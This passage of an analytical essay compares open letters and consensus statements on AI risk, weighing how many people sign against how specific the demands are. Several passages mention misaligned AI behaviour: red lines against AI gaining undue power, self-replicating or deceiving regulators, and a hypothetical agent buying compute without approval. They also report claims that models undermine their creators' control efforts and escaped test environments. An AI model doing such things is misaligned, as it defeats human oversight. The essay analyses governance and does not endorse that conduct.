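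The UN Declaration on Human Cloning, also on the campaign's list, is a less encouraging precedent than the organisers suggest when they call it a crucial global norm. Almost every government opposed cloning babies, and in 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty to ban it. Other governments wanted to ban cloning embryos for research as well, and the talks stalled. In 2005, the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration, which asks countries to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. Opponents of embryo research could read this as a total ban, while a country that considered the research compatible with human dignity could continue it. Even so, 34 countries voted against the declaration, including Britain, which said it would continue to allow the research. Governments have still not agreed on a treaty.

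Resolution 242 had a similar result. Diplomats have cited it in peace talks ever since, and still disagree about which territories it covers.

In the climate and chemical weapons cases, a permanent body met regularly and had the authority to fill in the missing details. The cloning declaration set up no such body, and Resolution 242 left the details to a UN envoy and to governments that were still enemies. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and the disputes over land and embryos may have been harder to settle. But the pattern supports Segerie's suggestion that a technical body should define and update the lines, and it suggests that having such a body matters more than having a precise first text.

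A much smaller case suggests that the type of document matters too. *The Burden of Ambiguity* (2018) studies a cooperative whose ambiguous job descriptions made important positions unworkable and led to a crisis. Its ambiguous bylaws, however, let members reinterpret the organisation's goals and make the changes they needed to become solvent. A call for negotiations is more like the bylaws, since nobody has to obey it on a particular day, while a prohibition that inspectors enforce is more like a job description.

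Starting with a precise line can also work. Campaigners demanded a complete ban on anti-personnel mines for years, and governments adopted one in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, although the United States, Russia and China did not join.

### The call's first year

The red lines campaign did prompt discussion. The organisers report discussions with diplomats from more than twenty countries and six workshops in five countries in the first six months. They write in the FAQ that the same six areas of risk, including loss of control, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, came up "independently" at every workshop. That overstates it, since the campaign had helped to convene the workshops and had named most of these risks in its call. It is also much easier to agree on areas of risk than on specific red lines. After the London workshop, The Future Society cautioned that the specific lines in its report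 did not represent "full consensus".

Some of those lines are quite precise. Participants discussed banning AI systems that update their own weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) while in use, and denying advanced models access to large financial services. So the experts could write specific lines once they no longer needed 200 famous people to sign them, but they could not get everyone in the room to accept them.

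Governments have not gone as far. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, was still asking for agreed red lines that September. Two weeks later, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they also asked UN members to consider a new body that would convene governments when AI crosses "agreed-upon thresholds". The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. The text leaves the thresholds to future negotiation, as the red lines call did a year earlier.

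The next day, the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned there that international dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In late November, Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). That timetable would end almost a year after the campaign's deadline. The day after that report, a UN committee passed a draft resolution on the UN's role in discussing civilian AI by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United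 States and the European Union had objected to the draft, even though it contained no red lines.

By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement the call demanded, but the call's ambiguity is probably not the main reason. The United States objected to global governance as such, and a precise list of prohibitions would not have removed that objection. Habryka's prediction also remains untested, because the signatories will have little reason to argue about what they meant until a government proposes a specific line.

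## Breadth of endorsement against specificity

Segerie's team left specific red lines out of their call partly because they expected such lines to drive signatories away. Most organisers want breadth of endorsement, meaning many signatories with different employers, countries and views. Many also want specificity, meaning a text that sets out who should do what, by when and to what measurable standard. The usual argument that they cannot have both runs as follows:

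1. Each demand that outsiders could check drives away some people who would otherwise have signed.
2. Journalists, officials and the public take a text more seriously when its signatories are numerous and varied.
3. Organisers want people to take their text seriously, so they give up detail to gain names.

Even if all this is true, the loss may be small. Suppose 1,000 people would sign a warning about AI that makes no demands, and each added demand drives away a tenth of those who remain. A text with five demands would still have about 590 names, and few readers would find 590 scientists less impressive than 1,000. But journalists would notice immediately if the 410 missing people included everyone who works for a leading AI company.

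A demand can also be precise without driving anyone away. Almost anybody would sign a request that AI companies publish an email address for safety complaints by 1 June. "Stop making AI more powerful" is much less precise, but most people who build AI for a living would refuse to sign it. People are usually put off by how much a text demands, and detail matters because it keeps them from underestimating that.

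### Eight statements compared

| Statement | Form and length | Signatories at launch | Who they were | Who should act | Numbers and deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Open letter, about 600 words | Over 1,100 | Academics and technology executives, but few people from the leading labs | AI labs, then governments | Six months; systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | 22 words | Over 350 | Academics and the heads of three leading labs | Nobody in particular | None |
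| IDAIS Oxford statement, October 2023 | Under 500 words | 19 | Mostly senior scientists from China and the West | AI developers and governments | A third of AI research budgets for safety |
| *Science* paper, May 2024 | Over 2,000 words | 25 authors | Mostly academics | Companies, funders and regulators | At least a third of AI research budgets for safety and ethical use |
| Red lines call, September 2025 | About 180 words | About 200 | Scientists, former heads of state, some lab employees | Governments | End of 2026 |
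| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | About 30 words | Hundreds | Scientists, politicians, religious leaders, artists | Nobody in particular | A condition for ending the ban, but no date |
| Containment letter, October 2026 | Open letter | About 400 | Scientists from 34 countries | Organisations testing AI, and governments | Testers should act immediately |
| Statement on Anthropic, November 2026 | Three sentences | About 90 | Safety researchers, AI ethicists, accelerationists | Nobody, although it accuses one company | None |

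Eight texts are too few to measure a trade-off, and they belong to different genres. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) asked for a third of research budgets and had 25 authors. Journal articles of this kind rarely have hundreds of authors, so the number isn't evidence that the demand put people off. Attendance at an IDAIS meeting depends mainly on the invitations. The table also leaves out texts that failed. A detailed petition that attracted only twelve signatures would support the argument, but hardly anyone would have heard of it.

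The open letters and short statements are easier to compare, and they don't show a simple trade-off between detail and number of signatories. The pause letter had the most signatories at launch and was among the most specific. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 in the letter's first days, and the Future of Life Institute's page for *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) now shows 31,810. The signatories called for a public and verifiable pause, and for governments to impose one if the labs would not pause themselves. They also listed measures for governments to develop, including liability for harm caused by AI and tracking of large pools of computing power.

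The extinction statement began with about a third as many names. The two totals are not strictly comparable, because the Center for AI Safety was selective about which names it published.

The pause letter had a narrower range of signatories than the extinction statement. The Decoder, a technology news site, found three DeepMind researchers, one Google developer and nobody from OpenAI among the first 1,125 names. Two months later, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement. Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press reported that Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer also signed it, after leaders at Microsoft, OpenAI and Google had rejected the pause.

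Some company heads did sign the pause letter, including Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, a company best known for its image generator. He also signed the extinction statement. But the proposed pause applied only to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, so it would have fallen mainly on OpenAI and a few close competitors. Executives elsewhere could endorse it with little harm to their own companies, and might even gain time to catch up.

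Variety among signatories can matter more than their number. If every pair of judgements from n people has the same correlation, ρ, their average is as reliable as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judgements. With a correlation of 0.1, 350 signatories are equivalent to about 9.7 independent judgements, 1,100 to 9.9, and 31,810 to just under 10. If the 350 instead came from two equal groups, with the same correlation within each group but none between them, they would be equivalent to about 19. Nobody knows the real correlations, so these figures are only an illustration.

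The superintelligence statement of 2025 helps to separate the effect of a statement's length from the effect of what it commits signatories to. It is only slightly longer than the 2023 extinction statement, and its signatories were at least as politically diverse. But Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who had all signed the 2023 statement, were not among the first signatories of the 2025 one. Signing in 2023 had required them to say that a danger mattered, while the 2025 statement called for a ban on technology that their companies might build.

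A long text can also attract a varied coalition. In March 2026, the Future of Life Institute helped coordinate a declaration with 34 principles under five headings, including keeping humans in charge and making companies accountable. Its supporters included conservatives, progressives, labour unions and faith groups, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). By July, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) had 908 individual signatories, including Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. The declaration's length may have helped because each group can find a principle it cares about, which is also why research agendas tend to grow.

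The containment letter of October 2026 came after AI models had broken out of test environments and into outside computer systems. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026) reports that the signatories wanted testers to isolate AI models from external networks, and an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious security incidents. Scientists from 34 countries agreed on this fairly detailed remedy after a visible failure, so events can make a specific demand easier to sign.

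Their demand also received a specific answer. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the EU's AI Act was already sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, a claim lawyers can check. If the scientists had only called AI safety a priority, she could have agreed without changing anything.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

The extinction statement is the best-documented case of organisers deliberately leaving out detail. David Krueger, a machine learning professor, later told Canadian MPs that he had initiated it, and that for most of his time in the field human extinction had been a taboo subject that researchers feared would damage their careers. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, explained the wording to The New York Times.

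According to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, the statement was short to unite experts who worried about powerful AI but disagreed about the exact risks or the right response. Hendrycks said the organisers had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that "dilutes the message".

Critics of consensus drafting usually complain that deleting demands dilutes a text, whereas Hendrycks thought that adding them would dilute it. Both can be right, because readers have less to act on when a demand is deleted and more to remember and argue about when one is added.

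Brevity also suited the purpose of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. The organisers wrote in its preamble that they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Suppose 300 researchers privately worry about extinction, but each thinks that only a handful of colleagues agree. A public list of their names corrects this mistake for all of them at once. If the text also demanded a licensing system, a worried researcher who disliked licences wouldn't sign, and colleagues might conclude that this researcher wasn't worried.

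The organisers first showed the sentence to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton. It then reached several leading labs, where some employees signed. The organisers confirmed each signature by email or through personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). This was a sensible precaution because the pause letter had briefly displayed some forged names.

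The statement had more than 350 signatories when it came out on 30 May. They included writers of standard AI textbooks, professors from Chinese universities, specialists in pandemics and nuclear weapons, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and a former president of Estonia. Although the statement was a single sentence that asked nothing of anyone in particular, Meta's leaders did not sign it, and nor did Yann LeCun, who then ran the company's AI research. The Spokesman-Review's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say* noted that the chief executives of Google and Microsoft were also missing.

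One complaint about the statement was that it didn't explain how AI could cause extinction. Roose remarked in the same article that researchers who expect AI to disrupt society sometimes don't explain how that would happen. The explanation matters because people who fear that terrorists will use AI to design a virus may want tighter controls on DNA manufacturers, while people who fear losing control of AI systems may want limits on how companies train them. Both groups can call preventing extinction a priority and still recommend spending money on different things.

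Naming one route to disaster would have excluded people who thought another was more likely. Krueger told O'Brien that he was not "wedded to some particular kind of risk" and could see many ways for things to go badly. The organisers could have added a short sentence saying that the signatories disagreed about how extinction might happen. This would have warned readers not to assume a shared explanation, and it probably would not have driven anyone away.

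Other critics objected to the subject itself. Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the statement "self-serving hype" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Baker argued it distracted the public from present harms, such as companies profiting from exploited labour and stolen data. Hendrycks answered that society could deal with present harms and future catastrophes at the same time. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asked why executives who were so afraid of the technology kept releasing and improving it.

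Goudarzi's question was harder to answer because the statement made no demands. An executive who signed could have been sincere, or could have wanted to look responsible without changing any plans. A demand that signatories change their plans would have helped outsiders tell the difference, although most of the executives would probably have refused to sign it.

Although short, the statement was also easy to misread. Two days after its publication, the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had signed it, wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and took the sentence to mean that AI deserved a similar effort. The headlines about extinction surprised him. He concluded that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction" and should "learn not to sign on to group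 statements".

The statement may have made extinction easier to discuss, but it recommended no action to governments, and specific proposals came separately. A week before the statement, Altman and two OpenAI colleagues had proposed an international body modelled on the UN's nuclear agency. Krueger, who initiated the statement, now wants governments to slow or pause AI development internationally, a much stronger demand than anything in it. He also told the MPs that the world was still not taking the necessary steps.

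### How audiences respond to expert agreement

Removing detail to attract more signatories is only worthwhile if audiences respond to the names. The best evidence comes from experiments on climate change. In 2015, Sander van der Linden and colleagues told Americans that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Participants' estimates of this agreement rose by about 13 percentage points. The researchers argued that this belief is a "gateway" to others, because people who learn that scientists agree become slightly more worried and then slightly more willing to support action.

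In 2024, Bojana Večkalov and colleagues published a larger experiment that tested the idea on 10,527 people in 27 countries. The same kind of message corrected many people's underestimates of scientific agreement by roughly half a standard deviation. It slightly increased belief in climate change and worry about it, but had no direct effect on support for public action. Some participants also read that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis, which made no further difference.

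These results fit Hendrycks's aim better than Krueger's. Hendrycks told Roose that even people in the field wrongly believed that only "a handful of doomers" were worried, and a statement with hundreds of famous names could plausibly correct that belief. Krueger wants people to support a pause, which would probably take more than evidence that experts are worried.

An open letter also gives readers less information than these experiments did. Readers who see "350 experts" don't know how many others declined to sign or never heard about the letter, so they can't work out a share like "97% of climate scientists." A survey can supply the missing total. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Many researchers were therefore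 concerned, but there was no consensus like the one on climate change.

Visible dissent can reduce the effect of agreement. In an experiment on Americans published in 2014, Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found that even modest disagreement among scientists lowered support for environmental policy. Derek Koehler found in 2016 that people judged expert agreement less accurately after reading a comment from one expert on each side of an issue, even when they could see how many experts took each position.

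Coverage of AI statements often includes this kind of comment. Journalists mentioned LeCun's refusal to sign in May 2023, and The News International did so again in October 2026, along with his view that engineering failures caused the recent security incidents. If Koehler's result applies to AI, organisers gain less than they might expect from adding a 400th signatory while one famous opponent is still available to reporters.

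Unexpected supporters may also be especially persuasive. Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs found in 2018 that corrections of false claims about climate change worked best when they came from Republicans, who normally have a political reason not to make them. An AI executive who warns about AI may have a similar effect. But readers who suspect the executive of advertising the product's power, as Baker did, may find the warning less credible.

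Nobody seems to have published an experiment that shows people the same AI statement with different lists of signatories, or the same signatories under a vague text and a specific one. Either experiment would test the trade-off more directly than the climate studies do.

### Shallow treaties and unequal promises

International relations scholars have studied a similar trade-off in treaties. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that governments usually comply with treaties because many treaties require little of them. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it requires governments to depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty that requires countries to cut pollution by 5% is shallow if a recession would cut it by 6% anyway, even if the target is precise and every country complies.

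The same test works for joint statements. An AI company could have accepted the extinction statement without changing its plans, so the statement was shallow. The pause letter was deep for OpenAI but shallow for a company with no plans to train anything larger than GPT-4. Most signatories of both texts had no power to carry them out.

Downs and his colleagues later suggested a way to reach a deep agreement without giving up wide membership. A few governments that want a demanding treaty can write it first, then admit others once they are ready to meet its standards. Organisers of a joint statement can do something similar by publishing a detailed text with a small group and leaving it open for signatures. The pause letter grew this way from about 1,100 names to more than 31,000. However, countries often join a treaty for benefits such as market access, whereas a scientist gets little from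 signing a letter late.

In 2004, the political scientist Michael Gilligan showed that the trade-off between broad and deep treaties depends on the unstated assumption that every member must accept the same commitment. Suppose Ana, Boris and Carla each run an AI company. They would give outside testers at most twelve, eight and three weeks, respectively, with each new model. If one rule must bind all three, the longest period they can agree on is three weeks, for a total of nine weeks of testing. If Emil's company joins and will accept only one week, the agreed period falls to one week and the total to four.

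If each company can make its own promise, the first three promise 23 weeks in total. When Emil joins, the total rises to 24 without weakening anyone else's promise, so the trade-off disappears.

Governments have used this approach with some success. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its limits, and every UN member eventually joined. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies from several countries, including China, promised to publish their own safety frameworks and set their own thresholds for intolerable risks.

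If the promises are unequal, Ana may withdraw her offer when she sees Emil's, because his company will finish testing eleven weeks before hers. A company that chooses its own threshold can also choose one it never expects to reach.

Gilligan's solution is harder to apply to scientists because they mostly make demands of other people. A professor who signs a letter about testing has no models to hand over. Signatories can instead endorse different parts of the text.

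### Keeping the names and the detail

The simplest method is to attach a supplement that nobody has to sign. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble to the extinction statement was more than twice as long as the statement. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), posted on 31 March 2023, explained that the pause would not cover all AI research, nor systems already on the market.

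The letter had more than 1,000 signatories by then, and the institute cautioned that its answers did not necessarily reflect their views. The organisers of the red lines call attached a similar warning to theirs. A supplement can explain what the organisers meant, but it cannot show that the signatories agreed, especially those who signed before it existed.

A companion report can include more detail. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (April 2023) made seven recommendations to governments, including outside audits, control of access to computing power, and measures to stop AI models from leaking. Most expanded on measures already listed in the letter. An official who wanted to act could start with the report, but could not claim that thousands of scientists had endorsed its details.

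Organisers can also collect names first and write the details later with a smaller group. The 2024 *Science* paper has 25 authors, at least seven of whom had signed the extinction statement, including Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In the abstract, Bengio and colleagues acknowledged "a lack of consensus" about how extreme risks arise and how to manage them, questions the one-sentence statement had left open. They then proposed answers in their own names. Readers can cite the statement for breadth of support and the paper for a plan, as long as they don't attribute the plan to everyone who signed the statement.

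Clause-by-clause signing would show most precisely what each signatory supports. Everyone would sign a short core text, then mark which of several demands they also supported, and the organisers would publish the results. Suppose 350 people sign the core text, 300 support mandatory incident reports, 220 support licences for the largest models and 90 support a pause. A government would learn that incident reports have much wider support than a pause, which neither a bare warning nor a single long letter could show. With this method, Moshe Vardi could have endorsed only the lines of the pause letter he agreed with.

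Some treaties already let countries join a broad agreement without accepting a stricter addition to it. More than 170 countries have joined the UN's main treaty on civil and political rights, and about 90 have also joined an optional protocol that abolishes the death penalty. Countries that execute prisoners did not have to block the protocol, because they could choose not to join it.

None of the prominent AI statements since 2023 seems to have used clause-by-clause signing. It is more work for organisers, who must record several answers from each person, and employees may find it harder to get their company's permission to sign a list of separate positions than a single sentence. Organisers may also dislike the results. For example, a campaigner who hoped to present 350 experts as supporters of strict regulation would not want it reported that three-quarters of them had declined to support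 a pause.

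## When revision makes a text more specific

If the need for agreement dilutes texts, a group's later drafts should be vaguer than its earlier ones. Outsiders can seldom check this, because most drafts are private. The best public test is the 2024 *Science* paper on extreme AI risks. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues first posted it as a preprint, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, in October 2023, about seven months before the journal published the final version. All 24 authors stayed, and Trevor Darrell of Berkeley joined them.

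### Two versions of one paper

| Subject | October 2023 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on safety and ethical use | At least a third of AI research budgets | At least a third of AI research budgets |
| Outside access to AI systems | For regulators, before release | For external auditors, on site, from the start of development |
| Burden of proof | Not assigned | On developers, who must make a "safety case" |
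| Rules for more capable systems | Standards that depend on capabilities | Requirements that take effect automatically at capability milestones |
| Emergency powers | Governments ready to pause development | Governments ready to halt development and deployment |
| Difficulty of control | Advanced autonomous AI "will pose" unprecedented challenges | AI "may soon pose" them |

Most of the recommendations became more exact. A company could have met the preprint's request for access by letting officials query a finished model a week before release. That would not satisfy the *Science* version, where Bengio and colleagues want auditors to be allowed to examine a model's inner workings ("white-box" access) and to train it further to see what it can be made to do.

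A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable, with claims that evidence could prove false. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already write them. Under the 2024 proposal, governments would set the risk thresholds, employ experts to assess each case, and hold developers liable if their claims turned out to be wrong. The preprint did not include safety cases or any of these measures.

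Disagreement may even have encouraged some of the added detail. Bengio and colleagues wanted policies that were "politically feasible despite disagreement and uncertainty about AI timelines", and proposed rules that tighten automatically if AI advances quickly and relax if it doesn't. Suppose Ana expects dangerous systems in two years and Carla expects them in thirty. They would probably not agree on a date for strict rules to begin, but both can accept rules that begin when a system reaches a certain ability, which Carla expects to take longer. The paper doesn't specify the milestones, so Ana and Carla could still argue about where to set them.

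The claims about AI itself became more cautious. The authors changed "will" to "may soon" and removed a statement that nobody knew how to align AI reliably with complex values. They replaced that statement with a less blunt but more informative explanation of how training goes wrong: the reward signal usually fails to capture everything the developer wants, and the training data never include every situation the system will encounter.

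The changes to the discussion of research breakthroughs are harder to classify. The preprint calls for breakthroughs to solve "some of today's technical challenges". The *Science* version says more weakly that leaps of progress "may be needed" in some cases, but a few lines later it says that one whole set of problems needs breakthroughs. It also admits uncertainty about whether technical work can solve the problems in time, a hedge that offers little reassurance. Another claim became more confident. The preprint says AI systems "may not need to plot for influence" if people hand it over freely, while the *Science* version says they "will not need to".

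The abstract's admission that the field lacks a consensus was also new. It did not make the text less detailed, since the authors go on to offer what they call a comprehensive plan.

### Why the paper changed

Referees and editors probably account for some of the caution. In a 1994 study, Steven Goodman and colleagues compared 111 manuscripts before and after peer review and editing at a medical journal. Almost every aspect of reporting they measured improved, with some of the largest changes in the discussion of limitations and the tone of conclusions. Peer review and editing at *Science* could likewise turn "will" into "may" without any co-author objecting.

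AI governance had also changed between the two versions. In October 2023, the authors could write that AI had no governance framework comparable to those for medicines or nuclear energy. By May 2024, the US government had issued an executive order on AI, governments had met at Bletchley Park, and the European Union had settled most of its AI Act. The authors called these "positive steps" but judged that they fell "critically short". The later text is also more than 50% longer than the preprint, which leaves more room for detail.

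Some of the most specific additions came from new research. For white-box access, Bengio and colleagues cite a January 2024 paper that called black-box access insufficient for rigorous audits, and for safety cases they cite a March 2024 paper on how to justify the safety of advanced AI. David Krueger, one of the 25 authors, had co-written both. Outsiders don't know whether he proposed the new clauses, but his case shows how a member of a drafting group can add to a text by bringing the others a detailed proposal they like.

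Some of the changes had already appeared in a second version of the preprint, which replaced "pause" with "halt", extended the power to deployment and put more of the onus on companies. The authors therefore strengthened the text over at least two revisions.

Two copies of the first version have different abstracts. Bengio and colleagues call the text a "short commentary" in one and a "short consensus paper" in the other. The *Science* abstract also uses "short consensus paper", which suggests that the commentary copy is the earlier draft, but that copy could equally be a variant for another outlet. The main text of the two copies is nearly identical and makes the same recommendations, so their order doesn't affect the comparison.

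A more serious limitation is that the public record starts with the October preprint, which 24 people had already agreed to put their names to. The two versions show that a group can make a text more specific after reaching agreement, but they don't show what the group gave up to reach it.

### The demand for one third

The request that companies spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety stayed the same size between the preprint and the version in *Science*. Underdal's law predicts that the least enthusiastic author will lower such a number, and some experts do want less. Concordia AI reports that one speaker at a forum it held in Shanghai proposed 10%, less than the group of 24 requested.

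The one-third target is less precise than it looks, because neither version sets a deadline or a rule for deciding what counts as safety research. The authors describe a third as "comparable" to spending on capabilities, but a company that put everything else into capabilities would spend twice as much on them as on safety. The 2024 *Science* paper also lets the money go towards nine research areas, up from five in the preprint, including defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks and influence operations. A company with a large cyberdefence team might therefore find it easier to reach the target under the 2024 version.

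It also matters that the demand fell mainly on other people's budgets, since none of the 25 authors ran a leading developer of general-purpose AI. Several did have commercial ties, according to the paper's acknowledgements. Shai Shalev-Shwartz was the chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and Jeff Clune advised Google DeepMind. Anca Dragan joined Google DeepMind only after the group had written the manuscript.

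The same fraction, a third, appears in the IDAIS Oxford statement, published the same month as the preprint. Six people put their names to both texts, so the match is not independent evidence that a third is the right amount. CHAI's published version of the Oxford statement calls for a "minimum spending commitment" of a third on safety from leading developers, and for governments to fund academic and non-profit work on safety and governance in at least the same proportion.

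In Beijing the following March, the group repeated the demand. By then the signatories included Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese AI developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. Both worked for companies that would have to spend the money. Their signatures suggest that a statement can keep a demanding number even when some of its signatories are not professors, although signing did not oblige either company to do anything.

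The Beijing text's figure of a third does not appear in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which came out of a meeting in Venice that September. The statement calls for new international funds for safety and verification research to grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research. The vaguer wording may not be simple dilution, because the Venice signatories were asking for something different. States, philanthropists and companies would pay into these funds to support independent researchers, and a third of the world's AI research spending would be an enormous sum to raise that way. It isn't clear from the text whether the signatories thought a new fund needed a new number and had no time to choose one, or whether somebody objected to a third.

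### From Oxford to Shanghai

The IDAIS statements are another test, because many of the same people took part repeatedly. The table uses the signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

| Meeting | Signatories | Number who had signed the previous statement | Treatment of red lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | 19 | – | Asks for them without naming any |
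| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | 11 | Names five |
| Venice, September 2024 | 31 | 15 | Points to the Beijing lines and adds early-warning thresholds |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | 18 | Asks for lines that others can verify |

Six people signed all four statements: Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, and two of the organisers, Adam Gleave and Fynn Heide. If repeated contact helps people write more precisely, the later statements should be more precise than the earlier ones.

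The first step on red lines was a clear improvement. The Oxford group recommended that someone define "clear red lines", and five months later the Beijing group wrote five of them. But the Beijing statement left out Oxford's rule that crossing a line should trigger the immediate shutdown of the AI system and every copy of it. IDAIS instead proposed a penalty for countries, which would have access to global markets only if an international audit found that their regulations met international standards.

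The duty to prove safety also became more specific from one meeting to the next. The Oxford signatories wanted developers to satisfy regulators that their systems would not cross red lines. The Beijing signatories suggested what might count as evidence, including rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs. The Venice signatories asked for a safety case whenever a model's capabilities exceeded an early-warning threshold, a level at which it might be about to cross a red line. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing. A regulator could start designing a procedure from that, though the Venice text is tentative about the last step, in which states "could require" independent experts to approve the safety case.

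Even after this improvement, the definition of a safety case was inconsistent with one published less than four months earlier. The Venice statement defined it as "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community", while the earlier *Science* paper defined it as a set of "structured arguments with falsifiable claims supported by evidence". Bengio, Hinton, Yao, Russell, Hadfield and Xue Lan put their names to both. A developer who submitted a careful written argument without an overall calculation of risk might satisfy the *Science* definition but not the Venice one.

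The gains were smaller in Shanghai. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* judged that much of the statement echoed earlier ones. The organisers' summary describes familiar requests for testing before and after release and for an international body to coordinate standards, and a newer emphasis on designing systems to be safe from the start. The description of the danger changed most, because new experiments on deception gave the signatories something more definite to agree on. Earlier statements had placed the danger largely in the future, but the Shanghai signatories wrote that some systems already showed "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts".

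### How exact are the Beijing red lines?

Naming a prohibition makes it more specific only if people can tell when someone has broken it. Four of the five Beijing lines depend on a qualifying word:

- An AI system should not "unduly" increase its power and influence.
- It should not "substantially" increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.
- It should not be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause "serious" financial losses or equivalent harm.
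- It should not be able to "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about whether it would cross the other lines.

The remaining line forbids systems that can copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". It doesn't specify how large an improvement must be, so even a small one would count. In that respect it is stricter than the similar example in the 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines, which covered only significant improvements.

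"Unduly" is the weakest of the four words because it means "more than is proper", and the line was supposed to settle what is proper. Suppose an AI agent runs short of computing power halfway through a task and rents more with its owner's credit card. One reader could consider this undue because nobody authorised the purchase, while another could consider it part of the job. Deleting the word would not help, since the line would then forbid an agent from gaining access even to a calendar. It would be clearer to prohibit systems from acquiring money, computing power or access that their operators have not approved. An agent could then still use a calendar with its operator's approval.

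The other three words describe quantities, so a technical body could replace them with numbers. "Serious" could become a sum of money, and "consistently" a share of test runs. For "substantially", researchers can give one group of people an AI model and another group only the internet, then compare how well the two groups do. Someone would still have to decide how large a difference to allow.

In the IDAIS London statement of April 2026, the signatories reported that controlled studies had found "substantial virology uplift" when people used AI to write laboratory protocols. The word "substantial" nearly matches the wording of the Beijing red line on weapons. One signatory could conclude that AI had crossed that line, while another could reply that writing a virology protocol is not designing a weapon. The London statement doesn't mention the red lines, so readers cannot tell whether the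 group thought AI had crossed this one.

The text became more specific about subjects than about thresholds, but this does not show that a Beijing participant insisted on softer wording. The scientists had little time, and each qualifier excludes some trivial case that a blunter sentence would have covered.

### A narrower subject in London

The London statement has the narrowest scope in the series and the most detailed recommendations. Earlier groups had discussed catastrophic risk in general, while this one concentrated on attacks that people might carry out with AI, first on computer systems and then with biological agents. The text, which appears in both languages in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), includes recommendations for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids, identity checks for users of the most capable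 hacking models, and early access for network defenders. The group also asks governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds that would delay a release, and to write them into a legal compact rather than rely on voluntary promises.

Its signatories assigned responsibility more plainly than before, saying that the United States and China had a particular duty to coordinate. They also forecast that, on current trends, non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities" within a year, or by about April 2027. "Certain" and "minimal" leave some room for argument, but the short deadline means the forecast could soon prove clearly wrong.

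Because its subject is narrower, the London text does not specify a share of research budgets, and it mentions the loss of control over AI, the central subject in Shanghai nine months earlier, only as a further risk near the end. The group's latest position on self-replicating AI is still the one in the Beijing statement.

Some of the precision also depends on the language. In the English original, "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The English footnote on non-state actors includes any non-governmental entity with the intent and capacity to misuse AI, while the Chinese one covers actors without government authorisation. A private company that hacks on a government's orders fits only the English definition, so whether the forecast comes true could depend on which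 version is used. These differences seem more likely to come from a hurried translation than from a negotiated compromise.

### Experiments with critique and revision

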